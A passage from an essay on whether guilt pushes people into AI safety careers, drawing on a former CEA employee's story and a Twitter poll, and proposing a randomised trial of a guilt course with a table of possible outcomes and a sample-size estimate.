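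The former CEA employee is the clearest example of both. Guilt turned him from an artist with many interests into a full-time organiser, and later it put him out of work for years. But even he doesn't think guilt was the only reason for his choice. When he tried to give up on doing good, he couldn't, because he cared about it as much as about music. Without the guilt, he might still have worked for the movement, but worked fewer hours and written more songs.

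He tested this idea with a new version of Singer's drowning-child thought experiment. He asked his Twitter followers whether they would still want to rescue the child if the universe had declared them good forever, whatever they did. Of the 697 people who answered, 96 per cent said yes. He admits that his followers aren't a fair sample. The question is also too easy, since almost anyone would get wet to save a child. A better question would be whether they would still leave a job they loved for AI safety if nobody, including themselves, would ever think less of them for staying.

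Asking people about their motives gives limited evidence, because many won't know the answer. Researchers could get more convincing evidence by making some people feel guiltier and observing what they did, but that would be cruel. They could instead try to reduce people's guilt and see whether their plans changed.

Researchers could recruit people who are thinking of moving into AI safety and say they often feel guilty about not doing more. Half, chosen at random, would immediately start a course on dealing with guilt, and the rest would start six months later. The course leaders would have to avoid recommending any career. At the start of the study and again at six months, everyone would fill in the same questionnaire about guilt, mood and how much they wanted to do AI safety work. The researchers would also record which jobs participants applied for.

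| Guilt at six months, compared with the waiting group | Applications for AI safety jobs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Fewer | Guilt had been driving some people towards the field |
| Lower | About the same | Guilt had made people unhappy without changing their choice |
| Lower | More | Guilt had been holding people back, perhaps by exhausting them |
| About the same | Any result | The course didn't reduce guilt, so the study can't answer the question |

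The explanations in the table are uncertain because a course that reduces guilt may also lift people's mood or give them more energy. It would help to measure guilt, mood and energy separately, to ask people who dropped their plans whether they regretted it, and to check on everyone two years later, when those who had taken AI safety jobs would know whether they wanted to stay.

The study would have to be fairly large. If 40 per cent of the waiting group applied for AI safety jobs and 30 per cent of the others did, researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than four times as many as the CBT Lab treated in its first three rounds. But 80,000 Hours turns down around 8,000 applications for career advice a year, and BlueDot has trained over 10,000 people, so the movement's organisations could probably find 700 volunteers.
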